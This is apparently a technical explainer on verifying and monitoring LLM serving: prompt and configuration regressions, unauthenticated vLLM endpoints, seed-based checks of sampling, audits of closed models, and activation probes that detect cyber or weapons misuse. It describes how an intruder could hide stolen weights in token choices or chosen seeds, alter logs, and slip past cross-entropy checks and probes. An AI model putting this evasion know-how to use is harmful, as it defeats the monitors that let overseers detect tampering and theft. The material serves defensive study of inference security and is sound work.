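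A prompt change can pass internal testing and still make a model perform worse. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited most final replies to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that engineers later removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance. They reversed the change after four days. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each affected model for every change to this prompt. It also gives changes that might make the model less capable a longer trial period and releases them gradually.

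The same update describes both a change to a default setting and a caching bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, partly because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the version that customers receive.

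### Endpoints that can change a running server

Some configuration changes don't require access to files. A serving engine accepts commands through endpoints, which are addresses that other programs can call over the network. vLLM's API key protects the endpoints whose paths begin with /v1, /v2 or /inference, but many other endpoints on the same port respond without a key.

| Endpoint | What it does | Key required | What the operator should do |
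|---|---|---|---|
| /invocations | Generates replies, like the protected chat endpoint | No | Block |
| /update_weights | Changes the model's weights | No | Block |
| /pause, /abort_requests | Stop generation or cancel requests in progress | No | Block |
| /tokenizer_info | Reveals the chat template, if the operator enables it | No | Leave off |
| /collective_rpc | Runs arbitrary internal commands in development mode | No | Never use development mode in production |
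| /v1/load_lora_adapter | Loads an adapter, if the operator enables it | Yes | Restrict to administrators |

The first endpoint lets a caller avoid the key and any limits that depend on the caller's identity. The second changes the weights in memory but not the files on disk, so file hashes can be misleading. Adapter loading requires the same key as ordinary chat requests, so enabling it without further restrictions would let any customer with direct access alter the model.

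The proxy in front of the engine needs a list of approved endpoints. That list should also cover plugins, since a plugin can register the same path as a built-in endpoint and silently replace it. The optional gRPC interface, another way for programs to call the engine, needs a firewall because it uses a separate port and has no authentication. A scheduled test from outside the network can confirm that blocked endpoints are unreachable.

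vLLM also loads its cached files without checking their integrity, and some of their formats can run code. An operator who checks only the model files would miss a change there. Cache folders should be writable only by vLLM itself.

### Building the comparison

The central document, a manifest, lists every approved part of the configuration with its version and hash. One or more responsible people sign it digitally, so a server can verify who approved it and that nobody has altered it since. Whoever deploys changes should not also hold the signing key, because one employee could then change a prompt and produce a valid manifest for it alone.

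A server should not start if its files don't match the manifest. The manifest has to identify models by hash, not by a label such as "latest". As infosecge warns, a publisher can replace the files under an unchanged label, and a server that downloads by label will then load the new ones without notice.

For decoding settings, the monitor also needs to record the values that remain after the server has combined all its sources. The following example shows how little the request alone reveals:

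| Source | Temperature | Top-p | Maximum tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine default | 1.0 | 1.0 | 16 |
| Model's settings file | 0.6 | 0.9 | – |
| Request | 0.8 | – | 5,000 |
| Gateway's limits | At most 1.0 | At most 0.95 | At most 2,000 |
| Effective setting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2,000 |

The caller did not set top-p, and the value came from a file that the operator may never have opened. If that file disappears, the effective top-p rises to the gateway's limit of 0.95. An alert on the effective value would reveal this change even though the requests stay the same.

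The monitor should repeat the comparison on every machine while the server runs, and alert the operator to any difference that a planned release doesn't explain. During a gradual release, two configurations are legitimate at once, so the manifest has to list both and the servers that should run each. A separate service should run the check, because an intruder who controls a server can make it report the expected hashes, and a compromised gateway can falsify its records.

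Trial deployments, which expose a small share of users to a new version first, can miss small effects unless they run long enough. Suppose 5% of replies are normally bad and a fault raises that to 5.8%. A standard statistical test needs about 12,500 rated replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial with a few hundred users may not produce that many in a day.

Fixed test prompts continue the check after release. If a fault affects a share *q* of requests and each affected reply fails the test, the number of test requests *N* needed for a 95% chance of finding it is

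$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

Detecting Anthropic's routing error would have taken 373 test requests at its initial rate of 0.8% and 18 in its worst hour. If just one misrouted reply in 20 looked wrong, the 373 would rise to about 7,500. Each test request has to start a new session, because Anthropic's system kept follow-up requests on the same server. Operators can supplement tests that follow the normal route with tests sent directly to every server, which take fewer requests and show which machine has the fault.

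The most useful tests have answers that can be checked without judging quality. At a temperature of 0, the chosen token should always be the one with the highest log probability. Checking this would have caught the dropped token that Anthropic found in December 2024, as long as the log probabilities came from a step before the fault. An operator can also check whole replies by recomputing them with a trusted copy of the model. The tests should include harmful requests that the model normally refuses, repeated enough times to measure how often it complies, because a change to the decoding settings can weaken refusals without affecting ordinary answers. Test requests should look like normal traffic and change from time to time, so that a tampered server can't detect them and respond correctly only to them.

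## Can the sampling step be checked after the fact?

Fixed test prompts show only how a server handles the operator's own requests. To check a reply to a customer, the operator can give a trusted copy of the model the same prompt, settings and seed (the number from which the sampler derives its random draws). If the copy produces different text, something may have altered the original reply. But numerical noise also makes text vary between runs on servers that haven't been tampered with, so the check has to distinguish noise from tampering.

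### Why the same seed can give different text

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds this to 101. A GPU keeps more digits, but it performs billions of operations per token, so rounding can still produce tiny differences in the logits. These can change which of two close candidates the sampler picks.

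The order of additions depends largely on batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, says replies vary mainly because batch size changes with server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). The problem also affects CPUs and TPUs. Different GPU types and software versions add variation. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, other requests in the batch can also affect which parts process a token.

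*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and gave 80 different replies. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, 2025) sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and mapped where the replies diverged. About 95% of the points on the map had only one next token, and most of the rest had two. For Llama 3.1 8B on the researchers' own vLLM server, 99.8% had only one. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from the conditions in a large hosted service. Once two replies differ in one token, the model continues from different texts, so the replies can end up very different.

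Code that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size can make runs identical on fixed hardware. A verifier could then check that the two outputs match. But many services mix GPU types and engines, so their verifiers have to allow for small differences.

### Checking one token

vLLM and many other engines choose tokens with the Gumbel-max rule. The engine adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. If the random numbers follow a particular curve, the Gumbel distribution, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. At a temperature of 1, the chosen token is

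$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_i \left(\ln p_i + g_i\right)$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the token's probability and *g<sub>i</sub>* is its random number. Anyone with the seed and the sampling code can regenerate the random numbers. Suppose that the model has three candidates:

| Token | Probability | Logarithm of probability | Seeded noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.2 | −0.31 |
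| Second | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.3 | −2.60 |

The server should return the second token, even though the first is twice as probable. If it returned the third, that token's score would be 2.90 below the second's, a much larger gap than ordinary rounding error produces. When Karvonen and colleagues tested honest servers with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was at most 0.15 for 99.9% of the tokens they could score. Without the seed, a verifier would have little reason to suspect the third token, because it had a 10% chance of appearing.

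Even so, one token does not prove a fault, because honest servers occasionally produced gaps near 2.9, though for fewer than one in 10,000 tokens on this model. The top-p cut-off is a likely cause. Rounding can put a borderline token just inside the cut-off on one machine and just outside it on another, so the two machines choose from different candidates. The verifier's own cut-offs removed about one in 2,000 tokens from honest servers.

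### How Token-DiFR checks a reply

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, applies this comparison to many tokens:

1. The server generates a reply and records the prompt, settings, seed and tokens.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which gives the logits at every position. Each position follows the server's own earlier tokens, so one difference does not affect the rest of the comparison.
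3. The verifier applies the recorded top-k and top-p settings and regenerates the noise from the seed.
4. At each position, it finds the token *t̂* that it would have chosen and measures how far the server's token *t\** falls behind:

$$\delta = \left(\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}\right) - \left(\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}\right)$$

5. It caps very large gaps, averages the results over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest servers.

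Here ℓ is a token's logit and *T* is the temperature. The gap is zero when the two tokens match, which usually happens more than 98% of the time. Checking a finished reply in one pass processes about three to five times as many tokens per second as generating it, so checking takes less computing time.

The researchers tested the method on three open-weight models with 2,000 prompts and deliberately misconfigured servers. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three, with honest runs from several GPU setups.

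| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1, not 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.9993 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

A provider might switch to 4-bit weights, a form of quantization, to save memory and computing costs. Token-DiFR detected this with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, but that figure includes alarm thresholds that would flag many honest batches. With only thresholds that keep the false-alarm rate below 1%, the score at 300 tokens fell to 0.977, and it took 1,000 tokens, still only a few replies, to reach a perfect score.

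The temperature result is more worrying for safety. In the earlier two-token example, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 increases the chance of a complying opening from 2.9% to 4.0%. This change was hard to detect with Token-DiFR on Qwen3-30B-A3B because about 99% of tokens stayed the same, and differences between GPU types masked the changes in the rest. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the verifier used the same hardware and engine as the server, and on the two smaller models even with mixed hardware. An operator can match the hardware when checking its own service, but a customer usually can't.

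The researchers also simulated a bug in which the sampler ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the top 2 or the top 32. Token-DiFR detected both versions on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap missed the top-2 version, but a score based only on the largest gaps detected it perfectly in batches of 10,000 tokens. A monitor should therefore compute both scores, since an average can hide rare faults such as Anthropic's dropped-token bug.

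A simpler check, cross-entropy, measures how improbable the reply's tokens are on average and needs no seed. It needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect some faults, including quantization, and a dishonest provider can fool it. When the researchers served a 4-bit model and lowered the temperature until its average cross-entropy matched the honest provider's, cross-entropy detected the change little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected it. However, cross-entropy detected the temperature change that Token-DiFR missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B, so both checks are worth running.

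### What the provider has to disclose

Token-DiFR needs the model's weights, the full prompt including any hidden instructions, the settings, the seed and the sampling code. An operator has all of these for its own service. Customers can get them for an open-weight model if the provider cooperates, but not for a closed model such as Claude.

At a temperature of 0, the sampler adds no noise, so the verifier doesn't need a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this to test five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B, checking about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's and Silicon Flow's results were consistent with the numerical precision the companies advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. At least part of the difference for Cerebras and DeepInfra probably came from an older chat template with an older system prompt. The test can reveal a changed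 template, but by itself it isn't enough to determine whether the change is harmful. A dishonest provider could also pass by running the advertised model only for requests at a temperature of 0.

The experiments did not cover constrained decoding. To check a reply generated with an output schema, a verifier would have to apply the same mask before choosing each token, so the server would need to record the schema. The experiments also did not cover speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or replaces them. Checking those replies would require the server to record how it arrived at each token.

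A companion method, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer tokens but requires the provider to return extra data. The server sends a compressed summary of its activations, and the verifier compares it with one it computes itself. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. But this method does not check sampling, because a dishonest provider could write any text, run the correct model over it and send valid summaries.

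Customers without the weights can only study the outputs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) tries to identify a model from how often it gives each possible one-token answer. It warns that some earlier tests used prompts so distinctive that a provider could recognize them and treat them differently. Output statistics can suggest which model is running, but they can't show whether a particular reply followed from its seed.

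### Finding model weights hidden in replies

Rinberg and colleagues use seed checks to detect theft of a model's weights. They assume that an intruder controls the inference server and tries to smuggle out the weights by hiding them in ordinary replies to an accomplice, who can choose the prompts. For example, if a sentence could continue with either "big" or "large", the choice transmits one bit. A text filter doesn't catch this because both replies are harmless.

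As a defense, the gateway logs every prompt, reply and seed, and a separate server rechecks a random sample. The seed determines nearly every token, so the intruder has few choices that would pass. If the verifier would accept any token in a set *A<sub>t</sub>* at position *t*, the reply can carry at most

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

bits. A position with one acceptable token carries nothing, and a position with two carries one bit. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens, the limit averages 0.02 bits per token.

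This requires that the intruder cannot alter the logs, control the verifier or predict which replies it will check. Every outgoing message must also answer an incoming one, and the intruder must have no side channel, such as the timing of replies. These conditions are hard to meet when the intruder already controls a neighboring server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having independent teams run several verifiers, or keeping the verifier almost entirely off the network.

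The scheme was tested on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it limited leakage to less than 0.5% of the maximum, which would slow a thief more than 200-fold. Stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

The comparison assumes that the thief could otherwise fill replies with arbitrary tokens, at about 16 bits each. Such replies would be gibberish that simpler filters could catch. A careful thief would keep the model's normal word frequencies, which leaves much less room for hidden data. Karvonen and colleagues' measurements imply about 0.4 bits per token for this model under the same sampling settings. The new limit is 0.08 bits per token (0.5% of 16 bits). Against a careful thief, the guaranteed slowdown would therefore be closer to 5-fold than 200-fold, although actual leakage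 may be well below the limit.

The per-token false-alarm rate is also unclear, because the paper's abstract gives a limit of 1% and its introduction gives 0.01%. If false alarms are independent, a 500-token reply has about a 5% chance of at least one at the lower rate and a 99% chance at the higher one. At either rate, an operator would have to combine results across many replies, users or machines before acting.

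Seed checks also fail if the two servers use random numbers differently to pick tokens. Hugging Face's software and Ollama draw one number between 0 and 1 and pick the token whose share of the probability range contains it. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a draw of 0.7 picks the second token. vLLM uses the Gumbel-max rule instead, so the same seed can lead to a different token.

Two engines that follow the same procedure can still use different random numbers at the same position. Ollama, for example, skips the random draw when top-p leaves only one token. Suppose the next two random numbers are 0.2 and 0.7, the current position has one candidate token, and the next position has three. Ollama uses 0.2 at the next position and picks the first of the three tokens. A verifier that draws a number at every position has already used 0.2, so it uses 0.7 there and expects the second token.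 The mismatch can continue through the rest of an honest reply. An engine can avoid this by computing each random number from the seed and the token's position, as Rinberg and colleagues do in their algorithms.

The check also depends on who chooses the seed. An intruder who can choose it could try many seeds until a reply carries the bits they want, and that reply would pass the check perfectly. Rinberg and colleagues therefore advise against letting users set seeds, but customers who run Token-DiFR need to know them. One solution is to combine a number from the customer with one the provider has fixed in advance, so neither controls the seed.

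### Auditing a model that stays secret

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to audit a closed model without revealing its weights. It relies on cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that each fix a piece of data without revealing it. The simplest kind is a hash of the data and a secret random number. If the owner later reveals both, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the data has not changed.

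The provider first publishes a commitment to the full-precision model. With each reply, the server sends a commitment to its logits and random numbers. An auditor sends ordinary-looking requests and, after each reply arrives, asks for proof. The provider must then prove that the tokens follow from the committed logits and measure how far those logits are from those the full-precision model would produce. Small differences are normal, but a cheaper model produces many large ones.

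The auditor needs to check only a small sample. Suppose that a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of the altered replies. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of finding one. The earlier formula for test prompts gives the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one:

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.1 \times 0.01)} \approx 3{,}000$$

The number does not depend on the size of the service. Guo and colleagues' test caught 1.3% to 10.3% of replies from models that used 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, and at least 42% of replies from a smaller substitute model.

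The 95% figure assumes that one flagged reply is enough to prove the provider is cheating. To protect honest providers, the researchers allow up to three flagged replies a day. With 3,000 daily audits and a 0.1% chance of detection in each, a cheating provider would exceed that limit on only about 35% of days, but would almost certainly exceed it at least once in a month.

Recording the logits lowered the server's throughput by at most 1%, but proving an audited reply took 400 to 900 times as long as generating it. If time is a fair measure of computation, 3,000 proofs a day could require as much computation as 2.7 million ordinary requests. That is under 0.3% of the workload for a service with a billion daily requests, but more than the entire workload of a service with a million. The prototype also runs its proofs inside a protected area of a CPU, so an auditor has to trust the chip's maker.

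This approach is much better at catching a provider that cuts corners on many requests to save money than someone who targets a few. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), which studies tampering in compressed model files, shows that rarer tampering needs proportionally more checks. If one request in a million is altered and the test catches 1% of those, an auditor would need to check about 300 million requests to be confident of catching one. Even that figure assumes the tampering isn't limited to requests that contain a secret phrase or come from a single customer.

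Token-DiFR would have an advantage here because the operator can apply it to real traffic, including the targeted customer's requests, and because it checks tokens against a seed that the gateway can choose. In Guo and colleagues' design, the server picks its own random numbers. The proof shows that the reply follows from them, but not that the server chose them fairly.

### Commitments to the computation itself

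A server can also commit to the activations inside the model. A Merkle tree makes these commitments manageable. It hashes pieces of data in groups, then hashes the results together until one hash remains. To prove that a piece belongs to the tree, the server supplies only the hashes needed to recompute the path from that piece to the top.

A language model produces so many numbers that these proofs become slow to check. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomials instead of hashes and arranges the data in the same shape as the model's arrays. With about 17 million values, verification took roughly 12 milliseconds, compared with 17 seconds for a Merkle tree. On LLaMA2, the scheme added 0.97% to the server's time, and checking needed no GPU and took 0.12% of the time of a model run. The customer checks selected layers that strongly affect the output.

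The scheme needs a trusted party to set it up and keep a value secret. A commitment also doesn't prove that the server did the right computation, since a server running the wrong model can commit to that model's activations just as easily. Baser and colleagues state that commitment checks alone "do not establish provenance", meaning that they don't prove where the committed numbers came from.

A mathematical proof of the computation can close that gap, but producing one is still very slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a run on Llama-2-70B that took about 13.9 hours for one inference, even though it proved only five of the computation's 163 chunks. Checking the proof took 46 seconds on a CPU and did not require the weights. The method also converts the model's arithmetic to integers, so it doesn't prove what an ordinary production server ran.

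*FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes what a proof for a production service should establish. The provider would commit to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. The provider would then prove that the share of computation outside normal rounding error and the share of tokens that break the sampling rule both stay below published limits. The proof has to cover the server's actual calculations, including its usual shortcuts, so the provider can't prove one version of the model and serve another.

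### When the computation is correct but unsafe

Suppose a caller sets a temperature of 2 and supplies a schema that forbids refusals. A harmful reply generated with those settings can still pass a seed check, because the verifier uses the same temperature and schema. A hidden instruction in an approved chat template would pass too. An intruder who changes both a setting and its log entry would also escape the check, so the operator still has to compare the recorded settings with the approved ones.

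The check is more useful for finding out why a harmful reply appeared. In the two-token example at a temperature of 1, the server picks the complying token if its random number exceeds the refusing token's by more than 3.5, which happens for 2.9% of seeds. If the recorded seed is one of those, the server probably worked as configured, and the operator needs to change the settings or improve the model's training. If the seed should clearly have produced a refusal, the operator should investigate the server.

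## What can a monitor read inside the model while it generates?

An activation probe can help judge whether a reply is safe, which a seed check cannot do. The probe uses the numbers that the model computes as it processes the prompt and writes the reply. Because the model already computes these numbers, a probe can score every token with very little extra computation.

### From activations to a score

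A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, the token's state is a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer adds its result to it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses a vector of 5,120 numbers per token from Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. The vector depends on the token and everything before it, so it can carry information about the conversation's subject and what the user seems to want.

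The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the vector *h<sub>t</sub>* at token *t* by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. The sigmoid function then turns this score into a value between 0 and 1:

$$s_t = w \cdot h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_t}}$$

Suppose a tiny model has a vector of 0.4, −1.0 and 2.0, and the probe has weights of 1, 0.5 and 1.5 and a constant of −1.5. The score is 0.4 − 0.5 + 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.4, which the sigmoid turns into 0.80. If the threshold is 0.7, the probe flags this token.

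Developers experiment to decide which layers the monitor reads. Alfano and colleagues compared three of Beam's layers and chose the input to block 26. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used one layer from the middle of the model. For Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues joined the vectors from every layer and found that using fewer layers let more attacks through.

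A probe also needs a rule for combining scores over many tokens. Suppose each harmful token scores 4 and each harmless token scores −3. In a prompt of 100 tokens, 50 of them harmful, the average is 0.5. If the same 50 tokens sit in a prompt of 900,000, the average is −2.9996, practically the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score instead gives 4 in both cases, but then a single harmless token with an unusually high score can trigger a false alarm, and a long prompt is more likely to contain one. A compromise is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average. In a window of ten tokens, one harmless token that scores 4 raises the average only to −2.3, while ten harmful tokens in a row give an average of 4.

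Training adjusts the probe's weights until its scores match the labels on a set of examples as closely as possible. Cybersecurity experts labeled many of the short prompts in the Gemini study. Anthropic trained its probe on the scores that a larger classifier gave to whole exchanges, and Alfano and colleagues had a language model label individual parts of each conversation.

Developers then set the threshold on separate data. Cunningham and colleagues let their classifiers flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Alfano and colleagues allowed 1% or 5% of difficult harmless sessions. Kramár and colleagues minimized a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Because the studies set their thresholds differently, comparisons of their detection rates are unreliable.

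A linear probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier. For a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many, because it has to process the text from scratch with its own layers. In earlier work at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*).

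### Long prompts and the probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini. It trained them on short prompts, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. But Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and a harmful request can appear anywhere in them.

To test this, Kramár and colleagues placed short requests, some harmful and some harmless, before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. The resulting prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also tested attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, and checked that the model's replies were still harmful. The table shows the results for several probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to act as a text classifier.

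| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
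| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Probe design found by AlphaEvolve | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token instead of counting them all equally. It still missed 88% of the long attacks, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens with small weights can together outweigh a few important ones. The moving average found nearly all the long attacks, but it also flagged about one in seven long harmless prompts and three quarters of harmless conversations about security.

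The researchers chose the ten-token window for further experiments. If *v<sub>j</sub>* is the score of token *j* and *a<sub>j</sub>* is its learned weight, the result is

$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

The window limits each average to a small part of the prompt, so the probe handles long prompts without having trained on any. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs, found a different design that performed about as well. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the best, but the choice of design mattered over 13 times as much as the starting point.

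Kramár and colleagues' probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language models, but the claim that they are also more accurate is too generous. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest weighted error in the main results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 2.21%, also did better than every probe. The chosen probe beat the smaller Flash Lite, at 3.71%, and flagged only 6.7% of short, harmless questions about security, compared with 14.1% for Flash.

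A server can also combine a probe with a language model, accepting the probe's score when it is very high or very low and using the language model otherwise. One such pairing had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges mostly overlap.

These results informed Google DeepMind's decision to put cyber-misuse probes into public versions of Gemini. The error rates come from the test sets, not from that deployment. The chosen probe missed more than two in five rewritten attacks, and the researchers say their methods do little against attackers who adapt. The Gemini probes also read only the input, so they cannot detect when a reply to an innocent request becomes harmful.

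### Anthropic's probe and its second stage

Anthropic's probe also scores the reply as the model writes it, which makes training harder. Each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. If two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards 0.5 throughout that paragraph, because half of the examples containing it are labelled harmful.

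Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to tokens where the probe already suspects harm. They first average the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single spike has little effect. If *s̄<sub>t</sub>* is the averaged score, the weight of its error during training is

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{s}_t}}{\sum_j e^{\bar{s}_j}}$$

If one position scores −4 and another scores 2, the first receives only about 0.2% of the weight, so the probe can score the harmless paragraph as harmless without a large penalty. A high score anywhere in a harmless conversation receives most of the weight, which discourages false alarms.

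The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the smaller of two separate text classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

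The probe and the text classifiers also tended to rank the attacks differently, so averaging the probe's score with a classifier's worked better than averaging two classifiers' scores. The researchers chose the averaging weights on the same exchanges they used to report the results, so the reported improvement is somewhat larger than it would be on new attacks.

In the complete system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku-based classifier. The final score is

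$$s_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, s_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, s_{\text{classifier}}$$

Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic in December 2025. The probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic for further checking, and the final score was high enough to refuse 0.05%, so roughly 99 of every 100 flagged exchanges scored too low to be refused. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have made the service unusable.

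The next table compares the complete system with three earlier versions. It gives the cost of the safeguards relative to the oldest version.

| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
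| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The saving is large and convincing. The evidence that the probe also made the system harder to break is weak, because the last rate is based on a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate of the two previous versions, testers would have found about two. In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, no tester found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. The refusal rate is slightly higher than in those two versions but well below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers.

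OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for monitoring the company's own agents, with activation probes as the lowest layer, below a language-model reviewer.

### Locating cyber misuse in a long session

A single score for a whole exchange is of limited use when an AI agent works for hours and most of its actions are harmless. An operator needs to know which request or action caused the alarm, so that the system can intervene there and let the rest continue. Alfano and colleagues built Iris Cyber Probe for this purpose.

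Their training set has 52,387 conversations, half of which contain nothing harmful. More than half came from deployed systems. Others came from an automated attacker, which gave Beam and other models harmful or harmless objectives. The attacker could adapt its approach, return to an earlier point or alter the results of the models' tools. Some of these sessions ran in real software containers, and in others a language model simulated the tools' responses.

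A separate language model then divided each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. It labeled each chunk by answering a fixed series of policy questions, and left the label blank if the answers did not determine one. This produced just over a million labeled chunks. A refusal can be labeled harmless even when the request before it is labeled harmful.

Iris is more complex than a linear probe but small, with about 350,000 parameters. It reduces the 5,120 numbers at each token to 64 features and passes them to a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of 128 numbers. The score at each token can therefore depend on earlier tokens, and the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the session.

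The researchers compared Iris with three language models that read the text. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, was the strongest of the three at the usual threshold. The table gives results at thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data.

| Test | Iris | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
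| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Isolated harmful requests detected | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The two monitors were almost equally good at deciding whether a session contained harm, but Iris was much better at locating it. Some of its lead in identifying harmful chunks comes from flagging more chunks, harmful or not, but it stayed ahead at equal false-alarm rates. On isolated requests, the text monitors did better at low false-alarm rates.

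The comparison also favors Iris because it was trained on about a million labels from the same process that labeled the test set, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one call per chunk. Part of the gap may therefore reflect agreement with the labeler. A text monitor trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison, though much more expensive to run.

The value of labeling chunks is clearer, because the researchers compared probes that differed only in whether they were trained on chunk labels or on one label per session. At one typical setting, the probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 for locating harmful requests and the one trained on session labels scored 0.641, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The session-label probe was slightly better at deciding whether a session contained any harm, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. A developer who tests a probe only on whole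 sessions could therefore pick the version that is worse at finding the harm.

Iris timed its alarms less accurately than its overall detection rate suggests. Of 2,828 harmful sessions, it raised its first alarm during the first harmful chunk in 56%, before it in 10% and after it in 28%. It raised no alarm in the other 6%. In harmful sessions, it also flagged 21% of the chunks labeled harmless, compared with 0.8% in sessions that were harmless throughout. The researchers read some of these flagged chunks and many seemed harmful, so the labeler had probably made mistakes.

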